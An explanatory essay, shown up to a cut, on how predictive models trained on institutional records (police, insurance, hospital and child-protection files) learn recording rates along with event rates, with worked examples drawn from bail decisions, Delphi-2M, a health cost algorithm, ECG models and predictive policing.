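# How AI agents that learn from institutional records inherit selection effects

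## How events become institutional records

An institutional record is an entry that an organisation makes in its ordinary work, for example to log an arrest, an insurance claim, a diagnosis or a complaint. Organisations keep these records to bring cases to court, pay claims, treat patients and mend pavements. They also train AI models on the records, and the models then help to make later decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count showing that more than 60 per cent of people in the United States live in places where courts use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Hospitals, schools and welfare offices use similar software.

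Many thefts never appear in police files, and many illnesses never appear in medical records. The event rate is how often a type of event happens, whether or not anyone records it. The recording rate is the share of those events that are recorded. When the recording rate varies from one kind of case to another, the recorded cases differ from all cases, and that difference is a selection effect.

### From event to entry

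An event normally enters an institution's records only after someone notices it, someone reports it or steps in, and an official writes it down.

Before a theft can lead to an arrest, someone usually has to notice the loss and tell the police. A drill missing from a shed can go unnoticed for months. A woman who comes home to find her bicycle gone from the yard has noticed the loss, but she still has to decide whether to call the police, and most victims of ordinary theft don't. Every year, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large national sample of households about crimes they have suffered, including those they didn't report. Using the answers for 2024, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 75.0 per cent of motor vehicle thefts, 40.7 per cent of burglaries and trespasses, and 25.4 per cent of other household thefts. Victims stay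 silent because they fear reprisals, think the police could not or would not help, or find the matter too trivial. Sometimes a witness or a school official reports the crime instead.

If the woman does call, an officer still has to write a crime report and someone has to find the thief. The R Street Institute's *Crime is falling, officials say* cites FBI data showing that police cleared 15.9 per cent of reported property crimes in 2024. Households reported only about 30 per cent of property crimes, so roughly one in twenty leads to an arrest. This estimate is rough because the household survey leaves out thefts from shops and other businesses, which the police figures include. Even so, a file of arrests for theft covers only a small and unusual sample of thefts.

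An arrest can also begin without a victim's call, when an officer on patrol sees something and intervenes. The same officer then notices the event, intervenes and writes the record, and the patrol route determines what the officer can notice.

An insurance claim goes through the same steps, but money has more influence on the decision to report. Suppose a burst pipe does £400 of damage to a kitchen, and the owner's policy excludes the first £350 of any loss. A claim would bring in £50 and might raise next year's premium, so the owner pays a plumber and doesn't claim. Next door, the same fault does £4,000 of damage, so the neighbour claims, and a claims handler opens a file, checks the policy and enters an amount. Because only the larger loss is recorded, burst pipes look rarer and more expensive in the insurer's data than they are.

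How long a problem takes to enter a city's records can depend on what it is and where it is. New York's 311 service takes more than three million reports a year from residents about things like potholes and fallen branches. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Their model assumes that a problem begins at an unobserved time, and that reports then arrive at random but at a steady rate until somebody deals with it. They used repeat reports about the same tree to estimate how long each kind of problem goes unreported. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimate was about 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to a pavement or sewer, which is harder to see, it was about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens.

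Slow reporting also means that some problems end before anyone reports them. If reports arrive at a steady rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ, and a problem that lasts a time T gets at least one report with probability 1 − e^(−λT). A hazard that a neighbour clears away after three days would enter the city's files about 74 per cent of the time in Manhattan and 50 per cent of the time in Queens. Residents of the two boroughs could therefore file different numbers of complaints even if their trees were equally dangerous.

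### Event rate times recording rate

Write x for the recorded features of a person or place: age, say, or neighbourhood. If nobody ever records an event that did not happen, then

P(record | x) = P(event | x) × P(record | event, x).

Among cases with features x, the rate of records equals the event rate multiplied by the recording rate. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, a machine learning paper where the recording rate is called the propensity score. The identity follows from splitting the records into those with an event behind them and those without, and assuming the second group is empty.

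The chance that an event is recorded is the product of the chances of success at each step in the chain. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The chance that a diagnosis reaches the file is then the chance that the doctor tests the patient times the chance that somebody stores the result.

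Suppose two districts each have 1,000 thefts in a year. The police record 20 per cent of them in District A and 40 per cent in District B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts in the year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recording rate | 20% | 40% |
| Records | 200 | 400 |
| Thefts behind each record | 5 | 2.5 |

Someone who knew the recording rates could correct the distortion. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the general rule that a record made with probability e stands for 1/e events. So 200 records at a 20% recording rate (200 × 5) and 400 records at a 40% rate (400 × 2.5) both represent 1,000 events.

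The files contain only the recorded counts, 200 thefts in District A and 400 in District B. Those counts would be the same if District A had 500 thefts, District B had 1,000 and the police recorded 40 per cent in each, in which case District B really would have twice as many thefts. The counts determine only the product of the theft rate and the recording rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg prove the equivalent result for city complaints: without the information in repeat reports, nobody can tell a place with few problems from one where few people report them.

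Low recording does less harm when the rate is the same everywhere. If both districts recorded 30 per cent of thefts, each district's files would hold 300. These counts would understate theft but still correctly show that the two districts had the same number. Similarly, Bekker and Davis (2018) note in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* that under a constant recording rate, a model trained to predict records still ranks cases correctly by event risk. If the recording rate varies with a case's features, x, the ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

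False records add a term. Some people report harms that did not occur, and officials make mistakes. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, write the rate of reports in a group as

true-report rate × event rate + false-report rate × (1 − event rate).

False reports matter most when events are rare, because nearly everyone could then file one. Suppose 1 per cent of people suffer some harm, 30 per cent of them report it, and 1 per cent of everyone else wrongly reports it. Out of 10,000 people, 30 file true reports and 99 file false ones. More than three quarters of the reports are false, even though a victim is thirty times as likely to report as a non-victim.

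### Three forms of selection

In the theft example, selection makes unrecorded events look like non-events. In police data, a household that never reported its stolen bicycle looks the same as one that kept its bicycle. Bekker and Davis give the example of diabetes. Medical records usually list the diseases a patient has but not those the patient lacks, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes can mean that the patient doesn't have it or that nobody has diagnosed it. Whether a sick person sees a doctor also depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are, so people with undiagnosed disease differ from those who have been diagnosed. Similarly, in computer security, Kumagai and colleagues point out that public blocklists of malicious activity tend to contain the widely known types.

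*Selective labels* are outcomes that can be observed only if an earlier decision allows it. For example, a court wants to know whether a defendant will miss a hearing. If the judge holds the defendant in jail, the defendant cannot miss it, and nobody learns whether they would have attended if released. That outcome is unknown because the judge's decision kept it from occurring, not because someone failed to observe it.

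Treating such cases as successes can reverse a comparison. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) gives figures for one jurisdiction in which judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 15 per cent of those defendants missed a court date. Judges set bail for the other 31 per cent. Of these, 45 per cent eventually got out and 9 per cent missed court. The wording suggests that the 9 per cent is a share of everyone in the bail group, including those who stayed in jail and could not miss court. If so, 20 per cent of the bail defendants who got out missed court, a higher rate than the 15 per cent among those released without bail. The defendants who never got out, about 17 per cent of the whole caseload, have no informative outcome.

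Some outcomes are hard to classify as known or unknown. If a judge sets bail that a defendant cannot pay, the defendant stays in jail even though the court formally granted release. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) counts these outcomes as unknown but acknowledges that this is debatable. The choice matters in practice because people who cannot pay bail make up roughly a third of those awaiting trial in US jails.

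Child protection works in a similar way. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline that takes over 15,000 calls a year about possible child mistreatment, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) analysed 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014. The data showed whether the county placed the child outside the home within two years only for referrals that a worker passed on for investigation. A model trained on these outcomes estimates the chance of placement among children whose cases a worker thought worth investigating, P(Y | X, D = 1), where Y is the outcome, X the recorded features and D = 1 the decision to investigate. The county would like P(Y | X), the chance among all children with those features.

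Selection can also enter when an official's choice determines who is recorded. A file of police stops omits the people whom officers saw but did not stop, as *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) emphasises. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination in what happens after a stop are also wrong, even for the people in the file.

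Suppose officers see 1,000 people from each of two groups. They stop 100 from the first group, only on strong suspicion, and use force against 10. They stop 300 from the second group, many on a hunch, and use force against 24. Among people stopped, the rate of force is 10 per cent for the first group and 8 per cent for the second, so the second group appears to be treated more mildly. Among people seen, the rates are 1 per cent and 2.4 per cent. The extra stops on weak grounds lower the second group's rate per stop. However, a commentary on Knox and colleagues, *bias both ways*, argues that under other conditions the same sort of data can overstate one type of discrimination while understating another.

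### Missing at random, and missing not at random

Statisticians sort missing data by what the gaps depend on. An outcome is missing at random if, among cases alike in recorded features, whether anyone sees it does not depend on the outcome itself:

P(seen | outcome, x) = P(seen | x).

An outcome is missing not at random if the chance of seeing it still depends on the outcome itself among cases with the same recorded data. The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because data that are missing at random can have very lopsided gaps, as long as the gaps depend only on what is in the file.

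Suppose judges deciding bail considered only age and charge, both of which are in the dataset. Among 25-year-olds charged with shoplifting, jailed defendants would then resemble released ones, so the outcomes of those released could be used to estimate the outcomes of those jailed. Now suppose judges also read a report saying whether a defendant has somewhere to live, the dataset omits this, and homeless defendants miss court more often. If judges jail more of the homeless defendants, those in jail would have missed court more often than released defendants of the same age and charge, so their outcomes are missing not at random. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* describes similar conditions in practice, where judges typically have bail reports with much more information than the researchers' dataset.

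Insurers learn of a loss only if it is large enough to be worth claiming.

Even when data are missing at random, some kinds of cases can have no observed outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the usual corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of having its outcome observed. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts release none of them, a model has no outcomes from comparable defendants and can only extrapolate from people facing other charges.

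In files that contain only events, such as thefts or diagnoses, whether an entry exists depends on whether the event happened, since non-events are never recorded. Bekker and Davis therefore apply the idea only among true events. "Selected completely at random" means that every event is equally likely to be recorded. "Selected at random" means that this probability may vary, but only with recorded features.

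### Why more records do not help

An estimate can be wrong because the sample was small or because of how cases got into it. More data of the same kind reduces only the first error. If the yearly counts in the two-district example are subject to ordinary random variation, one year of records puts the ratio of recorded thefts in B to those in A at 2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.4. Ten years of records, with 2,000 recorded thefts in A and 4,000 in B, narrow the interval to between 1.9 and 2.1. The true ratio of thefts is 1, which is outside both intervals, so the extra records only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

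The surveys that statisticians use to check official records can have a similar problem. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran an old and a redesigned version of its household survey side by side on random halves of the sample. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) reports 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households from the old version, with a standard error of about 2.5. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 138.0 from the redesigned version. That total includes vandalism, at 10.4 per 1,000, which the old version left out. Without vandalism the gap is still 30 per 1,000, many times the sampling error. The gap comes from differences in measurement rather than selection by the police, but a larger sample would not have closed it either.

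### Beliefs about records and beliefs about events

An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions based on its beliefs and sees some of the results. Its world model is what it has learned about how the world works, which it uses to predict or plan. A police force might use an agent to plan for the two districts. The agent learns from the files to expect about 400 theft records from District B next year and about 200 from District A. These are beliefs about records, and they may be very accurate. A manager deciding how many clerks each district needs to process crime reports should use them.

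A manager deciding where to install bicycle lockers needs to estimate how many thefts occur in each district. Relying on the recorded numbers would send twice as many lockers to District B for no good reason. The agent's track record doesn't reveal this problem, because the agent forecasts what the files will contain, and each year the files match its forecasts.

The two kinds of belief also diverge when the recording process changes. Suppose District A introduces an online form that makes reporting easy, and its recording rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Its records double to 400 while thefts stay at 1,000. An agent whose world model covers only records will interpret this as a rise in crime. An agent that represents the theft rate and the recording rate separately can consider that only recording has increased, so it has a reason to find out about the form before it moves any officers.

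## How a model trained on records learns the recording process

The police planning agent predicts twice as many theft records from District B as from District A, although the two districts have the same number of thefts. This can happen without a bug or a shortage of data, because developers usually train such a model by scoring its predictions against the records, and a model that predicts the records exactly gets the best possible score.

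### What log loss converges on

Most models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, and nearly all language models, learn by adjusting their parameters to minimise average log loss, also called cross-entropy. For a case with features x, the model gives a probability q that a record will follow. The loss is −ln q if a record follows and −ln(1 − q) if none does. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. When a record follows, the loss is about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1 per cent, compared with about 0.01 if the model gave it 99 per cent.

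Now take all the cases that share the features x, and let r be the share of them that have a record. The average loss over these cases is

L(q) = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is negative when q is below r and positive when q is above r, so the curve is lowest at q = r. The best prediction is therefore the rate of records, and with enough data a sufficiently flexible model will approach that rate for every x. The rate of records is the event rate times the recording rate, so the model learns their product.

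Suppose each district has 10,000 households and no household has more than one theft a year. The theft rate is then 10 per cent in both districts, but in District A only 2 per cent of households have a theft on file. A model that predicts 2 per cent for District A has an average loss of 0.098, compared with 0.149 for a model that predicts the true rate of 10 per cent. Because training reduces loss, it would move a model that started at the true rate towards 2 per cent.

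A developer might try to fix this by giving the model two parts, one for the event rate p(x) and one for the recording rate e(x), and training their product on the records. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time*, write out what such a model maximises. With s = 1 for a recorded case and s = 0 for any other, each case contributes

s ln[e(x) p(x)] + (1 − s) ln[1 − e(x) p(x)].

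The theft rate and the recording rate appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. A theft rate of 10 per cent with a recording rate of 20 per cent fits District A's files exactly as well as a theft rate of 20 per cent with a recording rate of 10 per cent.

Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 people, each with four features. Two features determined who had a disease, and the other two determined how long a diagnosis took. Half the people had the disease, and half of those were still undiagnosed when the study ended. The researchers measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

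| Model | AUC for the disease |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression, trained on diagnoses | 0.81 |
| Two-part model, all features in both parts | 0.57 |
| Two-part model, told which features affect diagnosis | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, trained on true disease status | 0.90 |

The unrestricted two-part model did worse than ordinary regression, and its results varied widely between runs. The part meant to learn about diagnosis had often learned about the disease instead. The restricted model did as well as one trained on the truth, but it depended on knowledge that came from the simulation's designers and was not in the records. In a version where the features had no effect on the time to diagnosis, ordinary regression also reached 0.90. This fits Bekker and Davis's point that a constant recording rate does not change the ranking of cases.

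### Delphi-2M and the missing hospital files

The same argument applies to models that predict the next item in a sequence. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the item that came next, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training sequences.

Delphi-2M is a model of this kind for medical histories, and the effect of recording on its predictions is unusually well measured. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, which recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, but it has only 2.2 million parameters and its sequences consist of diagnoses instead of words. Each history lists a person's diagnoses, from more than 1,000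 possible ones, with the age at which the person first received each, and the age at death. The model also receives the person's sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It predicts the next entry and the time until it occurs, and its loss is the sum of a log loss for the entry and a similar term for the waiting time.

Both terms depend only on recorded entries. A disease affects neither term if no doctor diagnosed it, or if the diagnosis is in a file that the Biobank never obtained. This second kind of gap is common. The Biobank assembled its histories from participants' own reports, family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, and it did not have every source for every person and period. A missing hospital file removes all the diagnoses that usually come from hospitals. So if a history contains one hospital entry, the Biobank had the hospital file, and more entries from it are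 likely to follow.

Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates on average ten times higher in people who already had other hospital records. For example, hospitals made 93 per cent of the recorded diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and the model predicted the disease at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital data.

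People who have been in hospital are also sicker than people who have not, and one hospital diagnosis often leads to another. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of these links may be true diagnostic pathways, or groups of diseases that doctors diagnose in the same setting, but they conclude that some are artefacts of the Biobank's incomplete sources. The tenfold figure combines the effects of real illness and missing records, and the predictions alone cannot separate them. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with a hospital history and 1 per cent of everyone else get septicaemia, and that the Biobank holds hospital files for all of the first group but only a quarter of the second. The recorded rates would be 2 per cent and 0.25 per cent, the same eightfold gap that complete files would show if the real difference in risk were eightfold.

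The Biobank's recruitment also skewed its data on deaths and disease. Most people joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. A model trained without correcting for this will put the risk of death at those ages far too low. The data also underrepresent diseases that kill quickly, such as some cancers, because only survivors could volunteer. The timing of some entries caused another problem, because the Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and body mass on the day a person joined, which is also when deaths first become possible in the data. A model could therefore have learned to predict a sudden rise in the risk of death after any entry about smoking, whatever the person's habits. The researchers prevented this by moving these entries to random dates, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They think this probably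 also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model.

The usual measures of quality don't reveal any of this. Delphi-2M had an average AUC of about 0.76 on people it had not seen in training, and its predicted rates closely matched the number of recorded cases in each five-year age group. But this good calibration only shows that the predictions agree with the records.

A test on another country's data is more informative. Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M, without retraining it, on the registers of 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUC was 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable test on later Biobank data, and the diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy to predict in the other. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register, which does not have the Biobank's uneven mix of sources. If the model had learned little beyond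 the effects of that mix, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, so much of what it learned must hold outside the Biobank. But the test cannot detect selection that the two countries share. If some people in both countries avoid doctors until they are very ill, their early illnesses are missing from both the training data and the test data.

The distinction matters more when people use such a model to simulate the future. Delphi-2M can generate a person's possible medical history for up to 20 years ahead. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign that there are now enough health data to model whole disease histories, which could be used to build systems that compare treatments by simulating their results. Most work on such systems is still retrospective or preclinical. The histories Delphi-2M generates are simulated records, with the gaps found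 in real ones. Shmatko and colleagues themselves warn against treating its links between diseases as causes that a doctor could act on.

### When the label is a substitute

An entry for septicaemia in Delphi-2M's data at least refers to septicaemia. But organisations often have no record of what they care about, so their developers train the model on a record of something related.

The best-known example comes from a 2019 paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they used commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The paper used the scores that one such tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, together with their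 medical and insurance data. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next, and its inputs did not include race.

The model predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Cost depends on both how ill people are and how much care they get for a given illness, and the model had learned the combination of the two.

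To estimate how this affected the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, with the same inputs but different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

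A count of chronic conditions also depends on recording, because it includes only conditions that someone has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the real gap in health was larger than the gap in the counts. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings do not depend on a diagnosis, though they exist only for patients who were tested. These measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

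An organisation can sometimes find a better label using little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, was enough to identify the least distorted of the cost and health labels. An organisation can make this comparison only if it has already recorded something other than cost.

### When more information makes the score worse

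Developers normally give a model every feature they have because they assume a useless feature will do no harm. That reasoning holds when the label is the outcome itself, but when the label is a record, some features help the model mainly by predicting who gets recorded.

Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the same undiagnosed chronic disease. Each year, Clinic A finds 20 per cent of its undiagnosed cases and Clinic B, which tests more, finds 60 per cent.

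| After one year, among patients with no diagnosis | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 960 | 880 |
| Patients who have the disease | 160 (16.7%) | 80 (9.1%) |
| Diagnoses in the second year | 32 (3.3%) | 48 (5.5%) |

Patients at Clinic B are now less likely to be ill, because a year of testing has found most of the cases. But they are more likely to receive a diagnosis in the coming year. A model given each patient's clinic will forecast diagnoses better than one without it, though it will rank the two groups in the wrong order for illness. Without that information, it would treat the groups alike, which is closer to the truth.

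Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general version of this. Compare two models that both predict the recorded label as well as possible. One uses the features X, and the other uses X and an extra feature Z. Measure each model's mean squared error on the true outcome. Then

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C.

V is the variance that Z adds to the predictions among cases alike in X, and it is never negative. C is the covariance between the predictions that use Z and the true outcome, among the same cases. If the label is the true outcome, C equals V, so the difference is −V and adding Z cannot raise the error. If Z moves the predictions in the wrong direction, C is negative and the error rises. Z can raise the error even when it moves the predictions in the right direction, because it lowers the error only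 if C is more than half of V.

A developer can calculate V from the records, but C depends on the true outcome, which is usually missing, so calculating it requires an assumption about that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can determine which of two models does better, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because true reoffending was unknown, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

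They also returned to the health programme, using a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients.

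Such features can look like ordinary risk factors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all statistically significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

### When only tested patients have a diagnosis

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe how selective labels can reverse a model's ranking, even if the model estimates the risk of tested patients perfectly.

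They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. It includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the muscle has not died. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows some cases clearly and others not at all. Doctors confirm the disease by threading a tube into the heart's arteries (catheterisation), which they do only for patients they already suspect have it.

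When a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors need some other reason to do the procedure, such as severe symptoms or a worrying blood test. The few patients with normal ECGs who have the procedure are therefore very likely to be ill. In the following invented figures, "visible" disease shows on the ECG and "hidden" disease does not.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
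| With hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| With visible disease | 0 | 200 |
| Tested | 170 | 900 |
| Ill, among tested patients | 80 (47%) | 270 (30%) |
| Ill, among untested patients | 20 of 830 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

In the normal group, doctors tested 80 of the 100 patients with hidden disease and 90 of the other 900. In the abnormal group they tested nine patients in ten, whatever else they knew. Bayes' rule gives the odds of hidden disease among tested patients with a given ECG:

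odds before testing × P(tested | hidden disease, ECG) ÷ P(tested | no hidden disease, ECG).

Among tested patients with a normal ECG, the odds are 1/9 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/9, a risk of 47 per cent. For those with an abnormal ECG, the two testing rates are equal, so the odds stay at 1/9, a risk of 10 per cent. A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that, among them, those with normal ECGs are at higher risk. If a hospital then uses the model to find patients whom doctors have overlooked, it will pick out the wrong people.

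Schubert and colleagues further trained three existing ECG models on 2,437 emergency department visits at an urban academic hospital, all of which led to catheterisation. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, a stand-in for acute coronary syndrome. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then checked the scores against major cardiac events in the next 30 days for 65,854 visits with no such testing. There the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

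The two tests used different outcomes, and cardiac events can happen for reasons other than a missed coronary syndrome, so the fall in AUC does not by itself prove the mechanism. A second experiment kept the patients and the outcome fixed and changed only the training label. The researchers trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had their coronary arteries examined, and applied the models to the same untested US patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3 per cent had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7 per cent of the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all these conditions together had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance.

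The theory predicts this result, but there are two complications. One of the three heart attack types can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model trained on it still performed well. Unstable angina and heart attacks were also separate labels in the Chongqing data, so a model could have identified angina partly by looking for ECGs with no sign of a heart attack. That alone would give low scores to patients in danger. It would still be a selection effect, because the data lacked healthy people with normal ECGs, whose records could have corrected the pattern.

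Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones is a common remedy for selection. In the simulations, weights based only on the ECG did not prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true chance of being tested did prevent it, but calculating them required the symptoms and other information that the model lacked, so the diagnoses were missing not at random.

### When the inputs are incomplete

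The gaps described so far are in the outcomes. Gaps can also occur in the features a model uses to make predictions, where they may look like normal values.

Allegheny County's child protection hotline uses a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help call workers judge referrals. The writer Virginia Eubanks objected that the tool relies on data the county collects only about families who use public services, and so unfairly targets poorer families. Her criticism prompted Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) to study how such data affect a model, in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. US authorities can often see medical treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but not treatment paid for by private insurers. The data may therefore show zero drug treatment for a privately insured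 mother who spent a month in it, the same as for a mother who never needed it.

Suppose a county has 500 mothers on Medicaid and 500 with private insurance, and 50 in each group have had drug treatment. The chance that the county will later remove a child is 20 per cent for treated mothers and 2 per cent for the rest. The county's file records treatment only for the 50 treated mothers on Medicaid and shows zeros for the other 950. The average risk among those 950 is about 3 per cent. If the county selects the top 5 per cent by predicted risk, all 50 mothers selected will be on Medicaid, although half of the high-risk mothers have private insurance.

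The effect is harder to predict when several features are related. Akpinar and colleagues analysed a linear model in which one feature is sometimes wrongly recorded as zero. The model gives that feature too little weight and shifts weight to features correlated with it. If all the features raise the predicted risk and tend to occur together, the group with more missing entries ends up with too few people above a high cut-off, as in the example. If the correlations are negative and strong enough, that group ends up with too many. They found that real data usually fit the first case.

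None of their experiments used the screening tool itself. The closest one used birth records from a US county to imitate a different Allegheny model, Hello Baby. Hello Baby predicts whether child protection services will remove a newborn from the family within three years, and Allegheny County uses it to offer voluntary help. When they erased the behavioural health data of mothers who were not on Medicaid, their model selected families on Medicaid about 10 per cent more often. The true effect of such gaps could be larger, because the data probably already lacked many private treatments. Leaving out behavioural health data altogether reversed the disparity between the insurance groups, and at strict cut-offs their model selected considerably more Black families.

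Learning the correct relationship between features and outcome did not remove the disparities either. Using a widely used set of criminal records with artificial outcomes, the researchers erased some people's prior offences and then trained a model only on rows that still showed at least one. This model recovered the true weights but produced larger disparities than one trained on the flawed data. It relied heavily on prior offences, which were still missing for some people at prediction time, whereas the model trained on the flawed data had learned to rely on other features. The researchers' correction reduced the disparities with little loss of accuracy, but it requires an estimate of how often entries are missing in each group. They obtained this estimate by assuming that entries go missing completely at random within a group.

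## What predictive policing systems learned from arrests and crime reports

Police forces have used real versions of the planning agent, and researchers have studied two in detail. PredPol, a company founded in 2012 and renamed Geolitica in 2021, sold software that forecast where crimes would happen. Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago police scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting, using a series of models known for most of that time as the Strategic Subject List. PredPol's forecasts relied mainly on crimes that people had reported, while Chicago's scores depended heavily on arrests.

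### How PredPol chose places to patrol

PredPol's software divided a city into squares with sides of 500 feet. For each shift it forecast the crime in every square, and officers received a map of the squares with the highest forecasts. Its only inputs were the type, place and time of past crimes in police files. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in square n at time t:

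λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The reasoning is that burglars return to streets they know and that one gang attack provokes another. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected burglaries a day at first and about half that a week later.

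The software doesn't count burglaries that nobody reports, so it ranks map squares by the burglary rate multiplied by the fraction of burglaries that are recorded. Any other model trained on records also combines how often events happen with how often they are recorded.

Almost sixty US cities used PredPol by 2015, according to *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023). In the large police department Jabri studied, officers received the 24 highest-scoring squares in their district and had orders to patrol them between calls. PredPol recommended about six minutes of patrol an hour.

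### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because it can also be measured without police data, using the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which a sample of Americans report whether they use illegal drugs. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

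Drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. But estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city, so the estimated number of users in each area depended mostly on how many people lived there.

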